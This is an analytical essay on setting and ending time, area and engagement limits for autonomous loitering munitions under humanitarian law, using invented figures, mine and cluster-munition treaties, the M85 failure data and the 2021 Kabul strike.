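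An authorization normally depends on several facts. If they change independently, their rates of change add. A strike on the requisitioned lorry beside the village road depends on the lorry's use, which changes 0.1 times an hour, and on the absence of civilians, which changes once an hour. The combined rate is 1.1 changes an hour, so the acceptable age is 2.8 minutes, only slightly less than the 3.1 minutes for the absence of civilians alone. The fact that changes fastest is therefore usually a good guide to the acceptable age.

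The rate at which any single fact changes is a poor guide to how old pictures can be when there are many slow-changing facts. Suppose the box contains 20 empty farmhouses, and the family that owns each one comes back on average once in 20 days. If there were only one house, pictures about a day old would be acceptable. With all 20, an average of one family returns each day, and the acceptable age falls to 74 minutes. A larger box holds more houses, so staff can rely on their pictures for less time.

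The rate at which a site changes, multiplied by the age of its record, explains what went wrong with the fixed sites in Iran. A mobile missile launcher that moves every 10 hours has a 5% chance of having left half an hour after it was seen. If a building changes its use on average once in 20 years, again an invented figure, a ten-year-old record of it has a 39% chance of being wrong. Checking the mobile sites first made sense because their records go out of date fastest, but the fixed sites still needed a check about once a year to keep the chance near 5%.

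### Where the model fails

Many facts change at predictable times rather than at a constant rate. Suppose a farm worker arrives in a field once a day, nearly always between 06:50 and 07:10. The average time between arrivals is 24 hours, so the formula gives a maximum picture age of 74 minutes at any time of day. That limit is needlessly strict at 03:00, but at 07:10 it allows pictures taken at 06:00, which are almost certainly wrong because the worker has since arrived. For a school day, a market or an agreed ceasefire, the commander should ignore the average and end the search before the event.

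The formula also gives the chance that a fact has changed at some point, which may be much higher than the chance that it is false when the weapon strikes. If a cyclist crosses the field every two hours on average and takes a minute to do so, the chance that one has crossed in the past two hours is 63%, but the chance that one is there at a given moment is under 1%. The formula therefore overstates the risk to people who pass through. It suits lasting changes such as a surrender, a new camp or a captured tank.

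The facts are also not always independent. Within the same hour, an armoured breakthrough can put civilians on the roads, lead to the capture of tanks and bring friendly troops into the authorized area. If staff add the rates of all these changes, they count the breakthrough several times. The true risk then lies between the risk from the fastest-changing fact alone and the sum of the risks from all of them.

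Staff also have to estimate how often civilians arrive. If they watch a crossroads for 20 hours and see no civilians, they can be 95% confident only that civilians arrive less often than once in about 6.7 hours. At that rate, they can rely on a picture up to about 20 minutes old, or roughly one minute for each hour of watching. To rely on a picture for two hours, they would need to watch for nearly five days without seeing anyone. A commander who has just reached new ground cannot have watched for that long, and both the enemy and the civilians may behave differently by the time the watch ends.

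The choice of *q* is a judgment about consequences, and the law sets no figure for it. A 5% chance that a tank has been abandoned mostly risks wasting a munition, while the same chance that a family is standing beside it risks their lives. The ICRC requires users to allow for reasonably foreseeable changes, and a change with a 5% chance may well be foreseeable. Staff can therefore use the model to reject a duration that is plainly too long, but passing the model's test does not make a duration lawful.

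The strike itself causes the largest error. An explosion brings rescuers, makes other people flee and may persuade nearby crews to surrender, so rates that staff estimated on a quiet morning no longer apply. Two missiles reportedly hit the Minab school. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that after the first, children gathered around teachers who were trying to protect them, and then the second struck. It gives no source for this detail, but anyone would expect children to behave this way.

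When the six-missile drone over the farmland hits its first vehicle, a second crew 200 metres away may climb out with raised hands, and a farmer may run across the field to help. On the invented figures in the table, the commander could then assume for only about half a minute that the second crew had not surrendered. Several munitions with one warhead each would have the same effect if they searched the same fields. Capping the number of engagements therefore also limits how stale the authorization becomes.

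### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

The model assumes that the first observation was correct. On 29 August 2021, during the US evacuation of Kabul, US drone operators mistook a man they were following for an attacker, and the resulting strike killed three men and seven children, all civilians. People chose the target in this strike too. The operators were on high alert because of an attack on US forces three days earlier. The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, blamed a series of assumptions that US personnel had made over eight hours, according to a news report that WebJosh reposted.

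Said also found confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for existing beliefs. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that he linked it to the stress that followed the earlier attack. The video showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch, but the team "100% did not pick up on the child," according to Said, as quoted by CBS News.

KTVZ's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* reported that he found "execution errors" and communication breakdowns but no violation of the law. The military was reviewing its own operation, so the legal conclusion deserves some caution. The finding about the child is more credible because the military had nothing to gain by inventing it.

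The suspicion about the man was false from the start, not outdated, and hours of watching did not correct it. The belief that no children were in the compound was false by the time of the launch, and the pictures that showed this were only seconds old when they reached the operators' screens. A strict limit on the age of pictures would have prevented neither mistake.

Doubt about the first observation leaves less time. If staff are only 97% sure that a fact was true when they observed it, and they want a 95% chance that it is still true at the strike, a fact that changes every 10 hours allows about 12 minutes instead of 31. If they are less than 95% sure to begin with, no duration is short enough. (This ignores the small chance that a false belief later comes true.)

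Said's report recommended cross-checking the intelligence better, including by asking what else the operators might be looking at. The pictures get older during such a check. Suppose ten more minutes of study raise the staff's confidence from 90% to 97%. For a fact that changes every 10 hours, the overall chance of being right rises to 95%, so the study is worthwhile. For a fact that changes every hour, the chance falls to 82%, and the staff would have done better to act at once or take a new picture. They should therefore start with facts that change slowly, such as what a building is for or whether a profile fits a local tractor, and check the road and the farmyards just before the launch. The report also recommended reviewing how strike teams check for civilians, which has to be done last because their presence can change quickly.

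### Whether a longer search can protect civilians

Some supporters of loitering munitions argue that a long search protects civilians. A munition with two hours left can circle until a tank leaves the village or the queue at a nearby bakery goes home, while one with two minutes left has to strike the tank or lose it. Devitt draws a comparison with an expert archer, who keeps control by sensing the wind and shooting during a lull. Devitt also imagines a child who walks into a targeted building after launch, and suggests that it would seem just for the projectile to abort or change course, which an ordinary shell cannot do.

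The argument is sound if the weapon, or a person watching through it, can detect what has changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people are near a tank 20% of the time. If a munition cannot detect people at all, one strike in five will happen while they are there, whether it waits two minutes or two hours. If it detects them half the time and holds fire when it does, about 11% of strikes will happen while they are there. If it detects them nine times in ten, the share is about 2.4%. These figures assume that failing to detect people on one pass does not make failing on the next more likely. People under a roof or a thick tree would go undetected on every pass, so waiting would not protect them.

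Even when a munition detects people well, most of the protection for civilians comes from the rule to hold fire, which works as well with two minutes left as with two hours. The extra time mainly gives the munition a second chance to hit the tank. This also helps civilians, because a commander who expects a second chance is more willing to set a strict rule.

A camera may show a child beside a vehicle, but not whether the army has borrowed a bus to carry soldiers, whether friendly troops have captured a tank, or whether a ceasefire began at noon. Each clear view updates the facts that a sensor can check. The others are only as current as the last human update, and the longest permissible search depends on which of them goes out of date fastest. A person with a working video link can update more of these facts than the munition can, since that person may also hear about the ceasefire. Devitt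 suggests that an armed drone may have to withdraw if it loses its communications and has only its own video and onboard processing, because these may not be enough to justify an attack.

In the farmland case, this can decide whether the acceptable age is hours or minutes. Suppose the munition reliably detects people near a vehicle before it dives, the box excludes every house, and the authorization otherwise depends on two unseen facts. Tanks change hands or lose their crews every 10 days on average, and a ceasefire comes every 30 days on average, with no sign that one is near. The acceptable age at 5% is about nine hours, so pictures two and a half hours old would be recent enough until the first strike. If the munition cannot detect people, the commander also has to rely on the 05:30 pictures to check for civilians. Beside a road where somebody appears every hour, those pictures would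 have been too old by 05:34, almost half an hour before the launch.

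## Combining the limits for one mission

A commander who has set limits on target class, area and duration still has to work out their combined effect. The expected number of false matches is the product of four quantities: the share of civilian vehicles that fit the target profile, the number of civilian vehicles per square kilometre, the area the munition sweeps in an hour and the hours it searches. Because these quantities multiply, no single limit guarantees a low total. For example, a two-minute search over a crowded town can produce more false matches than a two-hour search over nearly empty fields.

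### One munition in three places

Suppose the commander has the same munition as before, which sweeps 200 square kilometres an hour, detects 90% of the armoured vehicles it passes and wrongly matches 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000. These figures are invented. The commander may send it to an evacuated district, busy farmland or a town, and will accept an average of 0.05 false matches per mission, or about one in every 20 missions. Each place has two enemy armoured vehicles per 50 square kilometres.

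| Place | Civilian vehicles per km² | False matches per hour | Time until the average reaches 0.05 | Ground swept in that time | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuated district | 0.1 | 0.02 | 2.5 hours | 500 km² | over 99% |
| Farmland | 1 | 0.2 | 15 minutes | 50 km² | 97% |
| Town | 50 | 10 | 18 seconds | 1 km² | 42% |

At this false-match rate, the tolerance allows the munition to pass over 50 civilian vehicles, and each duration in the table is the time it takes to do so. The commander can therefore relax one limit by tightening another. If engineers halve the false-match rate, the allowance doubles to 100 vehicles, and the commander can authorize a longer flight, a larger area or a busier place. A smaller box can also allow more time. A box of 50 square kilometres in the evacuated district holds only five civilian vehicles. If false matches depend on a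 vehicle's shape and no other vehicles drive in, the average number of false matches stays at 0.005 however long the munition circles.

Such trades work only up to a point. In the evacuated district, the commander cannot use the full two and a half hours, because the evacuation may fail. If evacuations like this one break down once every 20 hours on average, then under the decay model the chance of a breakdown reaches the 5% tolerance about 62 minutes after the last check. A better target profile would not extend that time. If analysis, approval and flight have already taken 45 minutes, as they did over the farmland, about 17 minutes remain for the search.

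The one-hour limit is still the better one, because returning families would also stand beside real targets, where a correct match could kill them. Staff might object that a failed evacuation does not by itself cause a false match. Suppose they confirm the evacuation just as the search begins, and a breakdown would bring traffic back to one vehicle per square kilometre. If they weight the extra false matches by the chance of a breakdown, the average reaches 0.05 after about 1.8 hours. But that average does not include deaths from correct matches.

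In the town, the obstacle is the target profile. A one-hour search would need a false-match rate of 1 in 200,000, and to show that rate with 95% confidence, engineers would have to test the profile on about 600,000 civilian vehicles without a false match. The present profile allows a search of only 18 seconds, which is too short to be useful because the munition would have less than a 4% chance of finding an armoured vehicle. Shortening the search also doesn't raise the share of matches that are correct, because correct and false matches both increase in proportion to search time. Whether the search lasted 18 seconds or an hour, 58% of matches would be false.

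### Choosing the tolerance

IHL sets no figure such as 0.05. The ICRC says the legal definitions of a military objective and a combatant "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula". Persi Paoli and colleagues ask what minimum level of assurance a commander needs before using an autonomous weapon against an enemy warship, and whether that level comes from a legal requirement of "reasonable certainty", but they answer neither question.

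On a strict reading, there may be no tolerance for false matches, because the ICRC requires every strike that the user can reasonably foresee to be lawful, and a farmer's van is not a lawful target. The calculation would then help to show whether a false match is foreseeable, but not whether it is acceptable. Ten false matches an hour over the town are plainly foreseeable. Whether one false match in 20 missions over the farmland is foreseeable is open to argument, and a commander who accepted that risk could not defend the decision by the rate alone.

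Someone chooses a tolerance for false matches even if nobody writes it down. Engineers fix the false-match rate when they set the match score, and the officer who sets the duration decides how many vehicles that rate applies to. The commander knows what destroying a tank is worth that morning, but sees only one mission at a time. A tolerance of 0.05 false matches per mission means an average of ten over 200 missions, and only a headquarters is in a position to notice that total. In the fictional war that Persi Paoli and colleagues describe, each state's rules and guidance set the thresholds for autonomous engagement. Headquarters could sensibly set a maximum tolerance and let the commander choose a lower one.

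One benchmark is the weapon that would otherwise be used. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask whether an autonomous weapon would comply with the law at least as reliably as a non-autonomous one used for the same effect. If crews with a video link hit a civilian vehicle in 1 mission in 100 over the same farmland (another invented figure), accepting a 1 in 20 risk from the autonomous weapon would be hard to defend while the link works.

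The largest omission from the calculation is proportionality. A strike on an empty parked van and a strike on a full bus each count as one false match, and a correct match beside an occupied farmhouse counts as none. Suppose a drone with six missiles sweeps the farmland once and strikes 1.8 armoured vehicles on average, and one in ten of those vehicles is close enough to civilians for the strike to kill some of them. That makes an average of 0.18 such strikes per mission, more than three times the 0.05 false matches. Staff cannot add the two figures, because whether a strike near civilians is lawful depends on how many people are there and what the vehicle is doing.

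In one scenario by Persi Paoli and colleagues, an army has parked a mobile air-defence launcher on top of a hydroelectric dam. A weapon that struck the launcher would have identified its target correctly, but the explosion could damage the dam and flood the land downstream. A shorter duration or a lower false-match rate would not reduce that danger, so a person has to decide beforehand whether the weapon may strike targets on the dam.

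### Capping the number of engagements

A cap on engagements matters for a swarm (a group of munitions that operate together) and for a weapon that its crew reloads, but it adds nothing for a single munition with one warhead.

Suppose the commander launches 20 munitions, each over its own 50 square kilometres of farmland, and each just meets the tolerance of 0.05 false matches. Together they average one false match, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. To keep the whole swarm at 0.05, each munition could search for only 45 seconds. Staff will miss this if they check each munition's settings but don't add up the risks. The combined risk also goes unnoticed when two units send munitions over the same fields without telling each other.

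Errors can also cluster, which the average does not show. If all 20 munitions run the same software and low sun confuses them all, 19 missions in 20 may have no false matches and the other may have 20, which still averages one per mission. A cap of three engagements for the whole swarm would leave most missions with enough strikes for two armoured vehicles and limit the bad mission to three wrong strikes.

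To share a cap, the munitions have to keep a joint count over a radio link, which an enemy can jam. Without the link, the only dependable cap is the number of warheads in the air, so the commander would have to send the munitions in groups of three. The ICRC warns that complex swarms may behave in ways that arise only when their members interact. It finds it hard to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of such weapons, and concludes that those based on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature. If the ICRC is right, adding up the figures for 20 separate munitions gives the wrong total, because the figures can be added only if the munitions do not affect one another.

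A reloadable weapon needs a cap on total strikes that does not reset when it reloads. Without one, a drone that carries six missiles and returns to base twice to rearm during a two-hour authorization can strike 18 times under an order that staff assessed for six strikes.

Treaty law already contains a numerical limit of this kind. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans most weapons that scatter small explosives, called submunitions. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. The ICRC cites this exemption as a possible model for autonomous weapons. But the limit applies to each weapon, not to the whole attack, so a battery that fires 20 shells with nine submunitions each could still release 180.

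A cap can also be too low. If eight missiles approach a warship, a defensive gun that stops after three engagements leaves five in the air. On the open sea, where almost everything that fits the gun's target profile is a missile, a high cap adds little risk to civilians. Over the farmland, a cap of three might let most of a column of ten tanks escape, and the commander would have to accept that or find another weapon for the rest.

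### Limiting the situations of use

A limit on situations of use, such as a requirement that no civilians be present, lowers civilian density and so reduces both false matches and the harm to civilians from correct ones. A more accurate target profile reduces only false matches, so it does not protect a family standing next to a real tank.

The ICRC's proposed rule that no civilians or civilian objects be present would exclude all three places in the table. Even the evacuated district has one civilian vehicle for every ten square kilometres, and its empty farmhouses are still civilian objects. Taken literally, the rule would limit use mainly to open sea, airspace closed to civilian traffic, military bases and uninhabited land. It would exclude much of the ground where armed forces now want to use loitering munitions.

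A state that found this too strict could instead set a maximum density, such as one civilian vehicle per ten square kilometres, and exclude every house from the box. Staff would then have to count vehicles before each mission and could disagree about the count, a problem that a flat ban avoids. A commander may also need conditions on light and weather, such as permitting strikes only in clear daylight if that is when engineers measured the false-match rate.

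These conditions can lapse during the search, so they affect how long it may last. Suppose guards on the roads into the evacuated district reduce breakdowns from one every 20 hours to one every 100 hours. The model of decay would then allow about five hours after the last check, and the false-match tolerance would become the stricter limit, at two and a half hours. Ordering civilians to leave without guarding the roads would not provide this extra time.

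### Naval, land and urban scenarios

In real missions, munitions seldom fly evenly over evenly spread traffic. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, announced a "field manual" of realistic scenarios, which apparently became the *Scenario Compendium* by Persi Paoli and colleagues. The compendium describes two fictional states at war, Alpha and Beta, and gives favourable, adverse and uncertain versions of conditions such as visibility and civilian traffic. It reaches no legal conclusions and deliberately leaves out weapons' technical details so that each state can add its own. The traffic counts and false-match rates below are therefore invented.

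In the naval case, Beta wants to close a narrow strait to Alpha's navy and could station autonomous weapons there to engage vessels entering a defined zone. The ships come to the weapons, so the number of false matches depends on how many ships arrive, not on the area swept. If two merchant ships an hour enter the zone and the weapons wrongly match 1 in 1,000, the average number of false matches reaches 0.05 after 25 hours. But Beta wants a persistent barrier, and over 30 days the average would be about 1.4, with each false match an attack on a merchant ship. In the adverse version, naval and commercial vessels have very similar signatures. If the weapons then wrongly matched 1 merchant ship in 20, the average would reach 0.05 in 30 minutes.

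Persi Paoli and colleagues ask about this zone, "What level of risk is deemed acceptable?" They also ask whether a vessel's presence in the zone is enough to make it a military objective. It is hard to see how presence could be enough for a merchant ship that has merely strayed in. A commander who treated it as enough would be replacing the limit on target class with the limit on area, and every ship that entered would count as a target.

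In the main land case, Alpha wants to destroy a supply convoy at a canal bridge before it reaches a more populated stretch of road. The convoy includes two armoured vehicles, two military cargo trucks and an unknown number of commercial vehicles. One commercial vehicle carries special munitions or air-defence parts, but Alpha's staff cannot tell which one. Civilian traffic is also mixed in with the convoy.

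Suppose ten civilian vehicles cross the bridge while the convoy passes. A weapon limited to two engagements with armoured vehicles on the bridge within a few minutes would average 0.01 false matches, well within the tolerance. If staff added lorries to the target class and 1 in 10 civilian vehicles then fitted the profile, a single civilian vehicle on the bridge would be enough to exceed the tolerance. Tight limits on time and area cannot make up for a profile that does not distinguish military lorries from civilian ones. Alpha could therefore use the weapon against the escort, but the most important vehicle would get through unless a person found it.

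In another land scenario, Alpha attacks a 500-metre section of trenches and bunkers in the mountains, hours from the nearest settlement. The attack is limited to that section, and with no civilian traffic, the expected number of false matches on civilian vehicles is zero. But many of the targets are infantry, so a weapon that sought them out would fall under the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people. In one version of the scenario, there may be a small military medical post among the troops, with wounded soldiers inside, and fog makes it harder to tell who is who.

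In the urban case, Beta's soldiers occupy three adjacent apartment buildings, with a command post somewhere inside, infantry on the middle floors and an anti-armour team on the upper ones. The area is already tiny and the search could be short. In the adverse version, civilians are on the lower floors, and a clinic and a market are within reach of the explosion. A boundary on a map cannot separate one floor from another, and the legal status of each room depends on who is using it. Persi Paoli and colleagues list misidentifying a floor and damaging the building's structure among the main risks.

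The table's 18-second figure for a town is therefore no guide here, because the calculation counted vehicles on streets and the danger in this scenario is to people indoors, whom the munition would never have counted. The commander would need to know which floors are empty and what the explosion would do to the floors below. The commander could probably use that knowledge better with a weapon whose operator aims at one window than with one that searches for targets.

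### Limits that staff set separately or copy

Different people often control different limits, and each may treat theirs as independent. Suppose engineers lower the required match score to find camouflaged tanks, which doubles the false-match rate. An operations officer doubles the search to 30 minutes because the weather has slowed the enemy. A planner then moves the box to fields with twice the traffic. Each change looks modest, but together they raise the average over the farmland from 0.05 to 0.4 false matches per mission.

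Conditions also worsen together. In the apartment-block scenario, smoke from an earlier strike drifts through the district while civilians are still moving about. If fighting both degrades the sensors and drives people onto the roads, and each effect raises its factor fivefold, the expected number of false matches rises 25-fold. Persi Paoli and colleagues recommend that users start from baseline conditions and add complications step by step, and they allow users to combine several at once. Staff who change only one condition at a time would miss the 25-fold case, although it may be the most likely one in a battle.

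Limits from an earlier mission may not suit the next one, even if nothing went wrong the first time. If staff reuse the 15-minute search over the same fields on a market day, when there are five civilian vehicles per square kilometre, the average is 0.25 false matches. That is five times the tolerance, although the box, the weapon and the duration have not changed. Even under identical conditions, a clean record is limited evidence. After 20 missions without a false match, staff can be 95% confident only that the average is below about 0.15 per mission. They would need about 60 such missions to be equally confident that it is below 0.05. They would also need to know what each munition hit, which may be hard to find out on ground the enemy holds.

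## Ending, renewing and withdrawing an authorization

The farmland munition's two hours end at 08:00, but it may still be circling with fuel and a live warhead. Its permission to strike has to end, and then it has to fly home, land or destroy itself. Either step can fail on its own. A munition that stops attacking on time may still kill someone if it then glides into a village.

### How permission to strike can end

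Expiry, when permission ends without a new human act, is easiest to set with a timer. A timer needs only power and a correct setting, and the enemy cannot jam it. Staff should set it to a time of day, because a launch may be late. Suppose the commander approved strikes until 08:00, but the munition takes off at 06:40 with a timer that counts two hours of flight. It can then strike until 08:40, when the pictures from 05:30 are more than three hours old. A timer set to 08:00 would keep to the approved limit. However, a timer does not end permission early if circumstances change.

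An event can end an authorization before its time limit if the munition can detect the event. The munition must track its own position to stop at the edge of the authorized area, and it must estimate its navigation error to stop when navigation fails. That estimate works against jamming but may not work against spoofing. A drone with six missiles can stop after its first strike, but it cannot count another drone's strikes without radio contact. No sensor detects a ceasefire, so someone has to send a message unless the commander knows before launch when the ceasefire will begin.

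A person can also withdraw permission by radio, but the recall may not take effect immediately. In a hypothetical case, news of a new camp takes four minutes to reach the commander, who takes one minute to decide on a recall. If the munition listens for messages only once every ten minutes, to save power and avoid detection, the recall takes effect between 5 and 15 minutes after the camp appears. A recall that arrives during the final dive helps only if the munition can break off and has somewhere harmless to crash.

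Self-destruction ends an authorization by destroying the weapon. The CCW's amended mines treaty, the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), distinguishes it from two other mechanisms. Self-neutralization makes a mine inoperable without destroying it. Self-deactivation irreversibly uses up a part the mine needs, such as its battery. Battery depletion is a good back-up because it doesn't depend on a mechanism working.

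| What ends permission | What it needs | If radio contact fails |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | A timer, power and a correct setting | Still works |
| Leaving the area | The munition's position | Works while the position is accurate |
| Lost navigation | An estimate of the position error | Works, except against convincing false signals |
| First strike | A count of strikes | Works for one munition, but not for a group that shares a cap |
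| Ceasefire | A message, or an hour known before launch | Fails unless staff set the clock to that hour |
| Recall | A link, and a person who has learned of the change | Fails |
| Self-destruction | A trigger, and a charge that the original fault has not damaged | Works if a clock or an onboard event triggers it |

Any munition that can lose contact therefore needs a built-in time limit, and events should only shorten that limit. An order to search "until the bridge falls" never expires if the bridge stays standing, or if it falls where the munition's camera cannot see it.

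### The time limits in treaties on mines and cluster munitions

The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 forbids states to lay unanchored contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, unless the mines become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed. The hour starts when control is lost, so it limits only the period when nobody can intervene. It also limits area, since a mine that drifts at three kilometres an hour can travel at most three kilometres in that time.

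The convention does not explain why states chose one hour. According to its preamble, contact mines could not be banned for the time being, and the aim was to give peaceful shipping as much security as a war allows. For mines that stay anchored, the states promised only to do their utmost to make them harmless "within a limited time". The rules applied in a war only if every belligerent had joined the convention. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal history of the treaty, concludes that it has never strictly applied in any war since, and that it does not cover modern influence mines, which go off without contact. The study also finds that the convention still influenced the customary law on sea mines.

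The 1996 mines protocol allows much longer periods and adds maximum failure rates. Its periods and rates apply to anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, and to hand-laid ones outside marked and guarded areas. No more than 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Every mine also needs a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If the full 10% fail to self-destruct, the back-up has to disable 99 of every 100 of those. The protocol contains no reasons for the periods or the rates. States could postpone compliance for up to nine years for mines they already had.

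These numbers limit how many mines remain live after the fighting. For the first 30 days, every mine may be live, no matter who walks across the field. If a family that left its farmhouse returns after 20 days on average, the invented figure used in the decay model, there is a 78% chance that it has returned within 30 days. A commander therefore cannot cite the 30-day period as evidence that information about civilians stays reliable for a month.

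The mines protocol also lets states use human supervision in place of expiry. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines need neither mechanism if soldiers mark, fence and monitor the area and clear the mines before they leave. A mine that sprays fragments in one direction needs no fence for up to 72 hours if the unit that placed it stays nearby and keeps civilians out. But if an enemy attack drives the soldiers away, the protocol suspends these duties for as long as the soldiers cannot perform them. The mines then remain live without expiry or supervision. The 1907 rule handles that case better because its time limit starts when control is lost.

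The protocol sets no number of days for scattered anti-vehicle mines. To the extent feasible, they must have a back-up that stops them from working when they no longer serve their military purpose. Tying expiry to the reason for the attack is a better principle than a fixed one-month limit, but a mine cannot detect when its purpose has lapsed, so somebody has to guess the date beforehand. The length of these mines' "active life" was among the most controversial issues when states discussed tighter rules for them in the mid-2000s.

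The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if they meet certain design requirements, but it sets no time limit or failure rate. During the negotiations, some states wanted to exempt every submunition with a self-destruct mechanism, or every type that failed less than 1% of the time. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Landmine Action suspected that 1% was simply the lowest rate producers could reach in tests, not a figure derived from the harm to civilians. The convention does not explain its limit of ten either, but that limit affected weapons with built-in expiry. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009) records that, in connection with signing the convention, France withdrew an artillery shell that carried 63 submunitions with self-destruct mechanisms.

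### How the M85's self-destruct mechanism failed

The states that wanted to exempt self-destructing submunitions relied heavily on the M85, a 292-gram bomblet from Israel Military Industries. An artillery shell carries 49 of them and releases them several hundred metres above the ground. The shell's spin arms each bomblet, which should explode on impact. If it does not, a slow-burning fuse should destroy it. Britain assumed a failure rate of 0.74% when it fired more than 100,000 M85s in Iraq in 2003, and many states claimed a rate below 1%.

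In *M85* (2007), King, Dullum and Østern tested that claim against what clearance teams found in southern Lebanon after Israel's 2006 war with Hezbollah. The three came from a bomb-disposal company, Norway's defence research institute and Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines and unexploded weapons. At each site they estimated how many shells had burst overhead and counted the bomblets that had not exploded. The three sites with firm results had failure rates of at least 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%.

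These rates may be too high for the M85 as a whole, because clearance teams learned of a site only when somebody found duds there. But that bias is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap. If the true rate were 1%, about 61% of shells would leave no duds, and the rest would average 1.3 duds each, or 2.6% of their load. The researchers also left out bomblets from shells that had not opened properly, which excluded 43 duds at one site. After a brief visit to a different site, another clearance organization estimated a rate of 1.5% to 3%, but it recommended a full search because it expected to find more.

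Confusion with an older version of the M85 is also unlikely to explain the gap. Human Rights Watch says Israel made at least two versions and only the newer one has the self-destruct mechanism, but King and colleagues photographed the bomblets to tell them apart. They add that conditions in Lebanon were favourable, with mostly hard ground, good weather and professional gun crews who were not under fire.

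Norwegian tests in 2006 help explain the difference. Of 9,408 bomblets fired onto sand and gravel, 104 failed, or 1.11%. The impact fuse almost always works on such hard ground, so few bomblets needed the self-destruct mechanism. King and colleagues calculate that without it there would have been only 26 more duds. About nine in ten of the duds had never armed, and the mechanism works only after a bomblet has armed. The researchers found duds in which collisions, fragments or excessive spin had damaged the bomblet before it armed, disabling both the impact fuse and the mechanism meant to back it up.

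The M85's 10% failure rate can't be used to estimate how often a loitering munition's timer would fail, because a loitering munition does not spin like a shell. The shared cause of failure is more relevant. If the munition's timer, navigation and radio receiver all run on one computer, a fault in that computer can disable every way of ending the authorization at once. Engineers can reduce this danger by adding a separate circuit that keeps the warhead armed only while it receives power, so that a broken wire disarms it.

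Trusting a munition's built-in expiry can also make people less careful about their other limits. According to King and colleagues, Human Rights Watch argued that the promised low failure rate led British forces in Iraq to take less care with the M85. If staff think the munition over the farmland will certainly switch itself off at 08:00, they may worry less about a market that opens nearby at 08:30.

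Norwegian People's Aid reissued the study after Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention. Its *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) claims that no submunition on the market or in development changes the main conclusions. This claim carries less weight than the study's original counts because the organization campaigns for the convention and the notice offers no new field data. But a state that argues the opposite would need combat results, because test results misled users of the M85.

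### How many trials an expiry mechanism needs

As with false matches, engineers need 2,995 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and for a *p* of 0.001 this falls to 5% at about that many trials. According to King and colleagues, one failure raises the requirement to 4,742 trials and two raise it to 6,294. Showing that mines meet the mines protocol's limit of 1 in 1,000 would therefore require testing nearly 3,000 of them for 120 days each. The protocol requires manufacturers to design and build mines to meet that limit, but it doesn't prescribe a test.

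A back-up can reduce the number of trials needed. If two mechanisms fail independently, each about 3.2% of the time, both will fail in only about 1 use in 1,000. Engineers can show a 3.2% failure rate for each mechanism with 94 failure-free trials. But this calculation does not hold if the failures have a common cause, as many did in the M85. If 1 launch in 200 damages a circuit board that both mechanisms depend on, 5 munitions in 1,000 will stay active after their authorization ends. Bench tests of each mechanism separately would not reveal this problem.

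Engineers can test a switch-off without destroying the munition, so trials cost less than they do for bomblets. But 3,000 trials of one timer show only that the timer tested is reliable, and the next one from the factory may have a bad joint. Ground trials also leave out the shock of launch, cold air, a weak battery and jamming. A useful programme would fly many different munitions under those conditions, and few armed forces could afford 3,000 flights for one mechanism.

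A small failure rate matters more when more weapons are used. Israeli press reports suggested that about four million submunitions of all types fell on southern Lebanon in 2006, so even a 1% failure rate would have left about 40,000 duds. If a brigade launches 50 loitering munitions a day and 1 timer in 100 fails, one munition will outlast its authorization every two days on average.

### What a commander checks before renewing

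Suppose the munition has found nothing by 08:00 and has fuel for two more hours. The commander can renew the authorization by checking the facts and deciding again. The time limit on each fact restarts only if staff have rechecked it. A drone photographed the road at 07:50, and staff can rely on the picture for 31 minutes, until 08:21. They last confirmed the positions of friendly troops at 05:30 and can rely on that for three hours, until 08:30. The renewed authorization therefore has to end at 08:21, even though the munition could fly until 10:00.

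Staff also have to recheck facts that nobody doubted at launch. The munition's position error may have grown, or the false-match rate measured in testing may no longer apply because of fog. A drone with several missiles may already have struck, which changes what nearby crews and civilians are doing. The military advantage may also be smaller if the enemy column has turned back.

Each renewal adds to the risk that the original period was meant to limit. Over the busier farmland, a 15-minute search already reached the tolerance of 0.05 false matches. Seven renewals of 15 minutes bring the average number of false matches to 0.4, even though each renewal looks as safe as the original authorization. A headquarters therefore needs a limit on total time, after which somebody has to plan a new mission and justify the whole risk.

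The person who renews an authorization must be able to make the same judgments as the person who first gave it. An officer who comes on shift at 08:00 has not yet made those judgments, so a change of shift should end the authorization unless the new officer renews it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) suggests that whoever signs an autonomous weapon's instructions needs intimate knowledge of it, while senior leaders need a summary of its main decision points. By that standard, a general who knows only the summary should not bypass the officer who knows the weapon to renew an authorization.

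Recalling a munition requires less knowledge than renewing its authorization, because a mistaken recall may lose a target while a mistaken renewal may kill people. An armed force can therefore let many of its staff recall a munition but only a few renew its authorization. An enemy who forges a recall signal can make the munition harmless, but one who forges a renewal could keep it attacking after a ceasefire. The munition should therefore require stronger proof of who sent the signal for a renewal than for a recall.

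### How renewal becomes routine

Devitt warns that people supervising systems that do very little will stop paying attention and lose their sense of being in charge. Devitt also cites a concern in medical law about serious decisions turning into box-ticking. Renewals are prone to both problems, because most of them concern a munition that has found no target in a place where nothing has changed.

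Headquarters can look in its records for signs that an officer is renewing authorizations without a proper check. Suppose one officer supervises 12 munitions and has to renew each authorization every 10 minutes. That makes 72 renewals an hour, which leaves an average of at most 50 seconds for each. If a proper check takes four minutes, the renewal times alone show that the officer is not making one before every renewal.

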